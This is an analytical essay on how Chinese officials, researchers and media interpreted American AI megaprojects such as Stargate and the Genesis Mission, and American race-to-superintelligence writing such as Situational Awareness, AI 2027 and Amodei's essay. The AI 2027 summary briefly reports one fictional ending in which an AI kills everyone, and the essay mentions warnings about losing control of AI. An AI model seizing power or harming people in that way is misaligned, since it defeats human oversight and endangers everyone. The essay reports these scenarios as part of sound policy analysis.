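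This is the hegemony reading in a gentle form. The author doesn't accuse the United States of wanting to hold China back or suggest that the first country to reach AGI would win for good. The author seems to have had the weaker sense of 通用人工智能 in mind. The uses given for AGI run from "automated production to intelligent decision support", and the benefits include growth in cloud computing and upgrades across industry. Readers who knew the proposal only from *Global Times* would not have learned that the commissioners had written about machines that surpass the sharpest human minds.

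The author correctly identifies the commission as the source of the proposal and calls its prospects unclear. But a few lines later the author treats the proposal, which in December 2024 was only a paragraph of advice to Congress, as policy, and credits "this initiative" with making AI "a cornerstone of national strategy" in the United States.

The rest of the article draws lessons, chiefly that governments should concentrate people, money and materials on a few big technical problems. Chinese officials have long presented this approach as a strength of their own system, under the slogan 集中力量办大事 ("concentrate forces to accomplish big things"). The author criticises the American motive but plainly approves of the method.

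The Foreign Ministry held a press conference the day after the commission published its report, but the English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024*, does not mention the report. The day after the Stargate announcement, reporters asked about tariffs, TikTok, the Panama Canal and the Chinese version of Marco Rubio's name, but not about the $500 billion for AI, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on January 22, 2025*. A week earlier, the ministry had condemned the AI Diffusion rule at length.

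Two briefings are a small sample, and spokespeople mostly answer what reporters ask. But some of the reporters work for Chinese state media, which can ask about subjects the ministry wants to address. China News Service asked the question about the Diffusion rule. Chinese outlets asked about data flows and Thailand at the November briefing, and about Davos and American sanctions, among other things, on 22 January.

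A further case suggests that Chinese officials reply when an American AI plan would affect China directly. In March 2026 Shenzhen TV asked about reports that the Pentagon was discussing with leading companies how AI tools could find weaknesses in China's power grids. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" (*Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). A data centre in Texas has no such direct effect, and a government with its own ambitious AI programme would find it awkward to object to one.

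Beijing may also have been calm because people there saw little need to race. Steve Hsu, an American physicist, talked to Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024. According to a comment by the essayist Gwern, which Obsolete reprinted, Hsu reported that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in one, partly because of a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough. The account is third-hand and predates DeepSeek's success, but it agrees with what the scholar Lü Xiang said about the chip controls that winter, when he predicted that China would eventually catch up.

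### Stargate in a study for the science ministry

On 21 January 2025 Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Fortune's *The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a joint venture that would start with $100 billion and aim for $500 billion over four years, with SoftBank, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX as the first equity funders. The government promised executive orders to secure enough electricity. Trump talked mostly about "big, beautiful buildings", while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the project would let the companies "create AI and AGI in the United States", as Business Insider (2025) reported.

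Three months later, Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang (2025), two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published a detailed analysis titled *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* ("Challenges and lessons of America's Stargate Project for AI development in China"). They wrote it under a commission from the Ministry of Science and Technology on how China should plan its research, and were advising planners while Beijing was drafting its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Their views are not necessarily the ministry's, but the study has a more important audience than most commentary.

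Li and Yang open by claiming that Stargate integrates government, companies and research institutes to speed up the development of AGI and so consolidate America's 技术霸主地位, roughly its position as technological overlord. The word 霸主 shares its first character with 霸权, "hegemony". In the journal's English abstract, the phrase becomes "its position as a technology leader", so a foreigner who read only the English would miss the accusation. In the body of the article, they also argue that the project has explicit goals of competition and confrontation with China, and that the United States wants to limit China's influence in AI.

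Many of the features they attribute to Stargate do not belong to it. Their list includes multi-year government contracts, the same priority as defence projects, a framework for AI ethics, an agency to audit the money, and limits on foreign investors' board seats in key companies. The USCC had recommended the first two in November. The last is especially hard to reconcile with Stargate's Japanese and Emirati backers. A *Global Times* reporter had already written that SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, would chair the venture (Ni, in *松绑人工智能监管,面临多个现实挑战,特朗普公布5000亿美元AI投资计划*).

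The most likely explanation is that Li and Yang mistook the commission's advice and the companies' venture for a single programme. Such a mistake is easier to understand because none of the twelve entries in their reference list is an American document and, judging by the titles, none is about Stargate.

Li and Yang name three challenges for China in their abstract: a tighter technology blockade, fiercer competition in international markets and a struggle over top AI talent. In the body of the paper, they replace talent with data security and warn that the United States could use AI-driven cyberattacks to obtain Chinese training data and technical documents.

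The blockade argument is weak. Its main evidence is the Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued eight days before the Stargate announcement. Li and Yang write that Stargate then tightened export controls further, but they don't explain how a data centre company would do that. Trump repealed the rule the month after their article appeared and offered China the H200 in December. Washington tightened controls again in November 2026, but for reasons unrelated to Stargate.

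Their prediction about foreign markets was more accurate. The export packages in the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 were close to what they had feared. Their worry that American products would also take over parts of China's home market looks misplaced, since OpenAI does not offer its services there.

Li and Yang advise Beijing to learn from the American model. They want the state to set clear goals, put more money into basic research and core technologies, and bring companies, universities and institutes together, citing Huawei's work with universities on 5G as an example. They recommend building more computing capacity through 东数西算 ("eastern data, western computing"), a programme that sends computing work to western provinces with plentiful energy. They also want faster adoption of AI in factories, hospitals and farms, incentives for Chinese researchers to return from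 abroad, and a larger Chinese role in writing international rules and in open-source projects.

Li and Yang do not advise China to reach AGI first, or to prepare for the possibility that the United States does. Yet they name AGI as Stargate's core goal, and in one passage they describe AGI as a system that learns and creates for itself and gradually approaches human intelligence. Their advice would be strange if they thought such a system would settle the contest. They seem to have thought of Stargate as a very large industrial policy, which China should answer with its own. But public advice may leave out the most alarming scenarios, and their commission concerned planning rather than defence.

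Anyone who wants Beijing to spend more on AI also has an incentive to cite an American state megaproject, just as Helberg's claim that China was racing toward AGI was useful in Washington. Neither side needed to check the other's programme very carefully for the argument to work.

### Doubts about Stargate's money

The Chinese edition of *Global Times* understood the project better than the Academy's researchers did. Ni's report, published just after the announcement, described a joint venture in which SoftBank would handle the finances and OpenAI the operations. It also reported American doubts about where the money would come from.

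Zhu Shuai (2025), identified only as a "science and technology worker", was harsher about the motive in *美国能否打开“星际之门”存在变数* ("It is uncertain whether America can open the 'Stargate'"). Zhu thought Washington's final aim was to strengthen its technological advantage, dominate AI governance and technical standards, and weaken rivals' influence over international rules. Zhu also expected stricter controls on exports of chips and software frameworks, but doubted that the $500 billion would arrive, pointing out that Elon Musk, then a senior figure in the administration, had questioned it too. DeepSeek had just shown that a capable model could cost much less.

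By May the doubts had grown stronger. Li Zheng (2025) blamed Trump's tariffs for Stargate's difficulties in *“星际之门”困局需合作才能解* ("Only cooperation can solve Stargate's predicament"). Li is deputy director of the Institute of American Studies at CICIR, the Ministry of State Security's think tank. Tariffs, mainly on steel and aluminium, had raised the cost of building data centres by 5 to 15 per cent, and uncertainty about the next round made investors hesitate. Unlike the Manhattan Project, Stargate is exposed to these pressures because it has to earn its money back from customers, including foreign ones whose governments might retaliate.

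Li Zheng's second argument challenged the USCC's central claim by holding that being first mattered less in AI than it had in nuclear and space technology. Those technologies had clear goals and known technical routes, so the country that spent most could widen an early lead. In AI, Li argued, the preferred technical route had changed several times within a few years, and DeepSeek had shown that heavy spending no longer guaranteed a lead, so the United States could outspend its rivals and still not stay ahead.

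The argument is sound for an industry in which new methods spread quickly and followers can copy cheaply. Li Zheng did not discuss the case that most worries Americans who expect a decisive advantage, in which AI takes over AI research and the leader advances faster than others can copy.

For a while, Stargate's slow progress supported the sceptics. In July 2025 Huanqiu, the paper's Chinese website, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Stargate had completed no deal after six months and had cut its plans for the year to one small data centre. But in September the partners announced five more American sites. Li Zheng's distinction between a commercial venture and a wartime project has held up better than the prediction of trouble, because it does not depend on whether Stargate succeeds.

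### Two views of the Genesis Mission

Trump signed the order for the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that the Department of Energy would lead it. The mission is meant to combine the supercomputers at the department's national laboratories with the government's scientific data and with automated experiments. Its goal is to double American scientific productivity in ten years, according to *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. This time the government itself made the comparison with the bomb, in an order that calls the race for AI dominance "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as quoted in Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*.

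Chinese scholars disagreed about whether to take the Genesis Mission's comparison to the Manhattan Project seriously. Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University accepted it in *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, calling the mission a nationwide mobilisation of the same order as Apollo and the Manhattan Project, based on the scale of its organisation and the strength of the policy. They saw it as a sign of American urgency about the global competition in technology.

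Li Yan (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, rejected the comparison. Li heads CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, and wrote in English for China-US Focus, a Hong Kong site with many foreign readers. Li described the mission as an American effort to "solidify its dominance in AI" and said its urgency was clearly a response to China, although the order named no country. According to Li, Washington had discovered that chip embargoes and spending by its big technology companies were not enough, and was adding AI for science.

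Li Yan objected that an AI Manhattan Project could not work as the original had. The Manhattan Project solved a defined set of physics and engineering problems in secret, for one wartime purpose. AI advances through constant small improvements in data, algorithms and computing power, made by people in many places, and its benefits come from use across the economy. Technology, talent and capital now cross borders, so "no country can monopolize technology anymore". Li Yan expected a "protracted war" in which no single breakthrough would decide the outcome.

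Li Yan also saw practical obstacles. The administration was cutting federal research funding while launching a project that needs steady money for many years. The mission would use a lot of electricity when parts of the American grid were already short of power. Companies, universities and laboratories would also have to share data and intellectual property that they normally guard. Li Yan concluded that the Manhattan label was mostly political.

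Xin and colleagues were measuring American effort, while Li Yan was predicting what it would achieve, so their accounts conflict less than they appear to. A government can mobilise on a huge scale and still fail to produce a result comparable to the atomic bomb. Both accounts also accurately describe the Genesis Mission as a scientific research programme, and neither presents it as a plan for AGI.

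In one respect, the comparison fits better than Li Yan allowed. The Energy Department is also responsible for America's nuclear weapons, and Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* reported that the mission's first public challenges included weapons work. This is evidence that the mission has a military purpose, but not that it aims to build a superintelligence.

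In October 2026, Caixin published another objection, Adam Tooze's column *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's 'Manhattan Project'"). Tooze (2026), a British historian at Columbia University, observed that the White House had tied Genesis directly to the wartime project. He argued that the comparison creates urgency and drama but also reassures people, and so presents a sanitised picture of the danger. Li Yan had said that AI was a different kind of technology, whereas the caption to Tooze's column stresses its different origin in private companies and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising.

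Caixin labels the column as Tooze's own opinion, and he is a regular contributor, so it is not a Chinese interpretation of American policy. It does show that educated readers in China could find a public argument against treating American AI as a state weapons project, at a time when some Chinese commentators were coming to see it as one.

### How much control Washington has over the labs

Two weeks before Tooze's column appeared, the Chang'an Street Reading Club published a long essay by Zhou Li, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), which a Shanghai news site also carried. Zhou (2026) wrote that Washington now treats AI as an instrument of national security and is abandoning its old policy of leaving the companies alone. The essay has no official standing, but it shows how Chinese readings of American policy had developed since early 2025.

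Zhou's evidence comes mostly from 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was encouraging leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5 per cent of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government, and was promoting Stargate to consolidate America's advantage. Foreign media had reported that the American military used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. Yet the Defense Department had listed Anthropic, and according to Zhou other leading companies, as a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a supplier out of military work. Zhou saw this as a sign of deep conflict inside the American government over who should control AI.

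Later in the essay, Zhou writes that the United States is trying to turn its technological lead into global hegemony (全球霸权) through export controls, a technology blockade, control of standards and even direct government intervention.

The trend Zhou describes is plausible, but the evidence does not show nationalisation. A shareholder with the 5 per cent stake under discussion could not normally tell a company what to build. Blacklisting Anthropic would push a laboratory away from the state. That episode is better evidence of a quarrel between the Pentagon and a supplier than of a split within the government, because Zhou does not name two agencies that disagreed. Zhou also treats Stargate as a tool of Treasury policy, which is close to the mistake Li and Yang made the year before.

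Kuiken had pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were also contracts with industry, so the use of private companies does little to distinguish Stargate from them. Stargate differs because companies chose the goal and undertook to find the money, and by that test Li and Yang were wrong in April 2025. But the president had announced the venture at the White House and promised to help it get electricity. In China, an announcement like that from the top leader's office would normally mean that the state was in charge, which may be why Chinese planners misread the American one so easily.

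If Zhou's account of the share talks is right, the government was more involved with the laboratories by September 2026 than it had been when Stargate began. In that limited sense, the Chinese writers who expected more state involvement were right, but early. However, Washington increased its involvement by bargaining with individual companies and pressuring them, and Zhou gives no evidence of the single funded AGI programme that the USCC had proposed.

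## American essays and scenarios about a race to superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read, book-length essay published in June 2024. Two later American works about a race to superintelligence also found large audiences. *AI 2027* is a fictional scenario published in April 2025, and *The Adolescence of Technology* is a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

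None of these writers speaks for the US government, but they write far more openly than American officials do about gaining or losing a decisive advantage over China. Chinese commentators could have quoted them at length as proof that Americans want a permanent lead in AI, but few did. In a collection of 61 Chinese articles about such works, more than half did not mention competition between the United States and China.

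### What the three works say about China

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps large enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, compares a lead of one to three years with the technological edge that let an American-led coalition defeat the Iraqi army in a hundred-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner thought China could still compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He therefore argued that the United States and its allies should keep a healthy lead of perhaps two years, and offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win". Under the deal, China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for a share of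 its peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference. In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), though he thought they might work as defence contractors rather than become state property.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story about two invented companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and steals an OpenBrain model in February 2027. The American president at first decides against nationalising OpenBrain. By August the White House has plans to hand competitors' data centres to the company and has asked the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese ones, while Chinese overtures about arms control lead nowhere. In one ending, OpenBrain's AI kills everyone.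 In the other, Washington combines the leading American projects and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer this as a forecast and a warning. They conclude in their website's summary that the leading country will by default gain a decisive advantage, and that the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender".

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first on a list of those who might use AI to seize power, and writes of an "existential imperative" to keep it from taking the lead. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so Amodei fears a "runaway advantage" for whoever is ahead when that process speeds up. The essay recommends not selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to China, and using AI to help democracies' intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".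 A coalition of democracies with "predominance" in AI could then contain the autocracies. Amodei is more cautious than Aschenbrenner about state control, and wants limits on AI companies' defence work with the American government because a democratic government could also turn the technology on its own people.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both give Chinese readers grounds for the decisive-advantage reading, at least as a description of what some influential Americans want. Amodei uses the word "contain", which American officials avoid. He also raises the possibility, without fully endorsing it, that autocracy will no longer be an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. A Party official could reasonably take that as an argument for ending Communist rule, even though Amodei says he bears China no animus. *The Hopium Wars*, a Western critique of the plan for a democratic coalition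 with a clear lead, reports that Amodei calls this plan the "entente" while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

### How Chinese media covered them

The fullest account of the Chinese reception comes from Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who studied it during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) analyses 61 mainland sources about the three works and a fourth, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. The sources include technology and financial news sites, accounts on the messaging service WeChat, and threads on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The article gives no search terms or selection rules, so the percentages may not hold for Chinese media as a whole.

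| Work | Chinese articles | Likely total readership | Share mentioning US-China competition | State-affiliated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | hundreds of thousands | not given | none |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | hundreds of thousands | not given | one state-backed think tank |
| *AI 2027* | over 20 | over 1 million | 60% | The Paper |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | over 20 | over 1 million | 18% | The Paper |
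| All four | 61 | not given | 43% | as above |

Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, where threads about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views. *Situational Awareness* had a second wave of coverage about a year after publication, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reported high returns, so some of those readers were probably interested in his investing rather than his views on strategy.

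Duff classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on what the American authors had written. Some of these were still warm in tone. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared and compared AI to a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity. It described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known American advocates of chip controls on China. Duff calls the general pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement". The 85 per cent figure is better evidence for "serious" than for "sympathetic", since a writer who summarises an essay without comment may agree with it, dislike it or simply be working to a deadline.

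The neutral tone was easier to keep up because many sources had left out the passages about China. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a large financial site, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that names the Party as the chief threat. A Chinese headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". Another outlet, 硅星GenAI, reported Amodei's fear that someone would misuse AI to seize power, but only in general terms. Sources that mentioned US-China competition nearly always did so in passing.

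The 60 per cent for *AI 2027* represents roughly a dozen articles, and the 18 per cent for Amodei's essay represents four. Part of the gap comes from the works themselves. Duff describes the rivalry as a central theme of all four works, but the plot of *AI 2027* hardly makes sense without China, whereas Amodei deals with China mostly in one section of a long essay that also covers bioweapons and unemployment. A writer could leave that section vague and still summarise the rest fairly.

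State-affiliated outlets took little interest. Duff found only that The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news site in Shanghai, picked up *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and that a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. The Paper's article on *AI 2027* was republished from elsewhere, according to an earlier and smaller study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*. The article first appeared on AI Era's WeChat account, less than a day after the scenario came out, and Sina Finance republished it before The Paper did.

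That study examined nine items, nearly all from the first few days after publication: the AI Era article, a Zhihu thread, two Bilibili videos and five posts on blogs and social media. Several listed the scenario as 76 pages long instead of 71, which suggests that the writers copied from one another. Duff's 61 sources may likewise reflect fewer than 61 independent decisions about what to leave out, because other sites regularly republish posts from the big WeChat accounts.

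The AI Era article opened with a timeline from which the author had removed everything about China. It goes from early 2026, when programming becomes automated, to late 2026, when AI takes some jobs, and then to a breakthrough in March 2027. It skips chapters including "China Wakes Up" and "China Steals Agent-2". It also jumps from July to September 2027, which leaves out the most threatening American conduct in the story, a request by officials in August for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

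Similarly, one Bilibili user posted the first four parts of a podcast interview in which two of the scenario's authors explained it, with Chinese subtitles. The user stopped before the parts on the race with China and on nationalising the laboratories.

Writers with small audiences were more candid. A post on the programmers' site Juejin retold the whole scenario, including the stolen model and Taiwan, under the title "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". It had 24 views two weeks later. The blogger Liu Wei also covered the espionage and the nationalisation of Chinese research, but called China "East Big" (东大), a common online nickname. The study raises the possibility that Liu doesn't live in China.

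The Zhihu thread was the exception, with open discussion and a large audience. Its 155,480 views are hard to reconcile with the study's statement that engagement was uniformly low. Many users complained that the scenario was biased against China, and one asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when so many of the company's employees were Chinese immigrants. Others took it for "semi-science fiction", possibly written to influence American policy. One user, Hu Yiming, placed it within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" among people around OpenAI and criticised its treatment of semiconductor controls. These comments come closer to alarm at American intentions than anything in the professional coverage. But users could suspect lobbying without fearing that the scenario was right, and most of the critics seem to have doubted that the United States was about to win such a decisive victory.

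### Why the passages about China disappeared

Both studies favour the explanation that writers and editors censored themselves, cutting what might get them into trouble without anyone telling them to. The works appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, so the censors had not acted against them. Outlets also handled the passages about China differently. One changed a phrase, another deleted a paragraph, and some left the passages in. An order from above would probably have produced more uniform results.

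The risk to a Chinese editor, however, comes mainly from printing criticism of the Party. Amodei writes that the Party has the clearest path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare", and an outlet could lose its account for printing that. Reporting that Americans want to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up would be much less risky, since officials and state media accuse Washington of worse. When AI Era published its timeline in early April 2025, the two governments were raising tariffs on each other, and hostile coverage of the United States was acceptable. An author alarmed by American intentions could have left out the Chinese spies and still reported the American attack plans.

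Both may have been left out for a more mundane reason. Chinese rules bar websites and accounts without a special licence from publishing news and comment on politics, diplomacy or military affairs. A technology account therefore has good reason to avoid the whole subject, whichever country looks worse. That is still self-censorship, but it has little to do with what the author thinks of either government.

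Duff's other explanation is that readers of technology media care more about what AI will soon be able to do than about geopolitics. An editor shortening a long English text would then cut American strategy as readily as insults to the Party. This could also be why *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mostly about deterrence, attracted only six articles, although Duff points out that the subject is more sensitive as well as less interesting to these readers. But lack of interest can't explain why a translator would replace "CCP" with "large state entities", which saves no space. It also doesn't fit the Zhihu thread, where ordinary users kept returning to US-China competition and chip controls. International politics also seems to have been interesting enough to publish when the story was about cooperation. In April 2026 a widely republished Chinese commentary reported at length on an event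 at which Senator Bernie Sanders and two leading Chinese academics discussed the risk of extinction from AI, and it stressed the proposals for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

A state order is the least likely explanation. The early study raises it because the edited timeline appeared on two mainstream platforms, one of them state-owned. But AI Era published its version within a day of the scenario's release, which left little time for an order, and The Paper republished an article whose timeline already left out China. Neither study found evidence of an order, and Duff thinks individual contributors or editors most likely made the cuts.

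These explanations have different implications for whether China is alarmed. If officials ordered editors to cut mentions of the race, they had noticed it and did not want the public to think about it, and they could still have been considerably alarmed in private. If editors simply followed their readers' tastes, the coverage would show that much of the audience for technology news read these works as news about machines, with American strategy as background. If writers censored themselves, their opinions remain unknown. The evidence points to a mixture of cautious editing and reader interest, which suggests that Chinese technology media, at least, were not using the essays to warn the public about the United States.

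The early study suggests treating censorship as a signal. It expects Beijing to block foreign forecasts more consistently, control domestic discussion more tightly and issue an official line if it comes to see AGI as a security priority. A year later Duff found none of this in the coverage and concluded that there was no coherent state-led narrative about transformative AI. That is some evidence that officials weren't worried about the public discussion. It is weaker evidence of how they rated AGI because, as the study acknowledges, the censors concentrate on material that might mobilise large numbers of people. A long English forecast about computing is unlikely to do that, however seriously the leadership takes the subject in its internal documents.

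Duff also hopes that the coverage reaches policymakers. In his research on Chinese AI regulation, Matt Sheehan describes how academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates and bring them into rulemaking. If the essays reach officials this way, they may arrive with many of the warnings about losing control of AI but with much of the American strategy left out. Officials can also learn what Amodei thinks of the Party in other ways, including by reading his original essay.

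### Political readings and labelled translations

Guancha (观察者网) gave Chinese readers a more hostile account on 20 September 2026, in an article headlined "“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰" ("'China must not be allowed to catch up': America's AI giants grow ever more hawkish"). It opens by saying that an absurd narrative is spreading in the United States, where many AI executives and researchers seem to worry more about China's rise than about AI destroying humanity.

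The article quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and his warning that the free world's survival is at stake. It then states that the USCC adopted the same logic in its recommendation a few months later. This connection matters to a Chinese reader because it makes one man's opinion look like government policy.

Aschenbrenner's essay came first, and the commissioners' idea is plainly related to his, but it is harder to say whether they got it from him. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an American report on how to secure such an effort, people in Silicon Valley had been discussing a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea into the mainstream. The commissioners could have picked it up from the essay or from those earlier discussions.

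Much of the article relays a report in The Guardian, including the judgement that selfish economic motives and deep-rooted hawkishness lie behind the industry's fear of China. Guancha doesn't always mark where The Guardian's reporting ends, but its own voice is clearest when it contrasts the two countries. It asserts that China's understanding of AI has "always" been rational and pragmatic (始终理性务实), while Silicon Valley and American politicians play up a "China threat" to distract from their own industry's failings.

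The Guancha article presents containment, hegemony and commercial self-interest as American motives. It also mentions decisive advantage, but in a quotation from Aschenbrenner. Guancha treats that prospect as a symptom of American hawkishness and does not discuss what would happen to China if Aschenbrenner were right. Despite its angry prose, the article gives readers little reason to be afraid.

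Guancha also writes "China" where Amodei wrote about the Party. One article on a commercial site can't show why others made their cuts, but it shows that by September 2026 a Chinese outlet could report American plans for supremacy in detail. Naming the Party seems to have been more sensitive than reporting those plans.

Think tanks handle such texts differently, by translating them and attaching a warning. In October 2026 the Institute of Public Policy (IPP), a think tank in Guangzhou, did this with an article from the American magazine *Foreign Affairs*, published as IPP评论's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) ("Former Google CEO and Stanford scholar write jointly"). The article is by Eric Schmidt, the former Google CEO who also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*; the historian Niall Ferguson; and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at Oxford. They describe the United States and China as two "AI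 empires" that make other countries dependent on their chips, models and cloud services. They think the race may be decided by who can afford it rather than who reaches AGI first.

The IPP's editors warn readers that classing China as an "empire" shows an obvious Western cultural background and ideological bias, and tell them to read such language critically. They don't object to calling the United States an empire, which is close to what Chinese officials mean by hegemony. They still recommend the article as a useful guide to the possible moves of Western countries (西方国家的可能动向). They read Western strategic writing partly for such clues, much as American analysts read *Qiushi*. Because the editors included the warning, the translation could keep some claims unflattering to China, such as that Beijing is strengthening its control over infrastructure in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

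Fudan University's AI governance centre chose a more conciliatory text, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank that does much of its work for the US government. Yuan (2026) introduced the centre's Chinese version in March 2026 under the same title. The report is about preserving people's ability to direct their own future as AI grows more powerful. It calls for a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable enough for people and AI to live together. The centre's editors added that the views were the American authors' alone.

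The report's finding of a "limited but meaningful" basis for cooperation struck the editors most. In the passage they quote, the United States and China share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity ...". The editors used this to argue for joint action towards "a shared future for humanity", which echoes one of Xi's favourite diplomatic slogans. They could easily have turned it into an accusation, because China would more or less lose that capacity if an American lead in AI became irreversible.

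## The language of dominance, from "Winning the Race" to "Super Intelligence"

American officials are usually vaguer than Aschenbrenner or Amodei about what winning would mean, but they too use the language of victory. On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. In its opening statement, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

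The hegemony reading fits the Action Plan easily. In the introduction, the White House predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global AI standards and gain economically and militarily. The plan also has a containment side, since the White House wanted stricter enforcement of chip controls and less Chinese influence in international bodies. There is less evidence in the plan that the United States seeks a decisive advantage. Trump wrote of achieving and maintaining "unchallenged" dominance, which sounds final, but the need to maintain it implies that the United States could lose it. The White House also did not explain where the race would end.

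### The reply from Shanghai

Three days later Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second to Xi, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that a few countries and companies held most of the key resources, and warned that technological monopoly and restrictions would turn AI into an "exclusive game" for them. He also mentioned a shortage of chips, so he almost certainly meant American restrictions. His complaint about concentration is more awkward for Beijing than the one about restrictions, because most governments would count China among those few countries. Li also proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI, as Semafor reported in *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025).

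The same day, the conference issued a Chinese plan, which China's Foreign Ministry published in English as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Its thirteen points present AI as "an international public good" and call for fewer technology barriers, respect for national sovereignty, help for the Global South (broadly, the developing countries) and a central role for the United Nations. The plan doesn't mention the United States, but anyone who had read *Winning the Race* that week could see the contrast.

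The Chinese plan cannot have been as much of a retort as its timing suggests. A thirteen-point international plan takes more than three days to negotiate, and the organisers had fixed the date of the conference long before. But Trump had commissioned the American plan in January, so Beijing had six months' notice of roughly what to expect.

The document also carries less weight than its American counterpart. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, which compares the two, points out that the White House published its plan directly, while China released its plan at a conference. It treats the Chinese plan as a sign of where policy is heading, not as instructions to ministries. The Foreign Ministry did publish the full text on its website, so Beijing evidently stands behind the wording.

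### Xi's solo and symphony

In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote speech at the same conference himself. Chinese commentators have most often repeated his line that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not "some country's solo" (某个国家的独奏). The usual phrase is "certain countries", but 某个 refers to a single country. It can mean "a particular" country or "any one" country, so a listener may hear an accusation against Washington or a principle that would also apply to China.

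Chen Zhimin (2026), in the *People's Daily* article *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* ("Three ways in which China leads global AI governance"), quotes a speech on AI in which Xi urged countries to jointly oppose overstretching national security in AI and placing one's own security above that of others. Chinese ministries had been making the complaint about overstretching national security in response to chip controls since 2022. Xi's use of it gives it the highest authority available.

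Xi's published remarks on what would happen if one country won the AI race concern countries other than China. He warned against a "new historical injustice" in AI, meaning that the Global South might miss out again, as it had in earlier industrial revolutions. Zhai Yun (2026), who works at the Central Party School, where the Party trains its senior officials, described how this might happen. In *在“全球合作的交响”中推动人工智能发展* ("Advancing AI in a 'symphony of global cooperation'"), published in *Guangming Daily*, Zhai wrote that chips, data and talent are gathering in a few countries and large companies, and that once this early gap becomes entrenched, the strong get stronger and the weak get weaker.

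That argument partly resembles the decisive-advantage reading because it describes a lead that reinforces itself. But the losers are countries that cannot afford to train large models, and China is not one of them. Zhai complains that the leaders make the rules "behind closed doors" and divide the technology with a "small yard, high fence". In Zhai's account, poorer countries supply data and markets while others set the prices. Zhai does not name Washington or use the word "hegemony", but the argument matches the hegemony reading in nearly every respect.

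### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, a year after Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Huanqiu. The signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, and did not include the United States.

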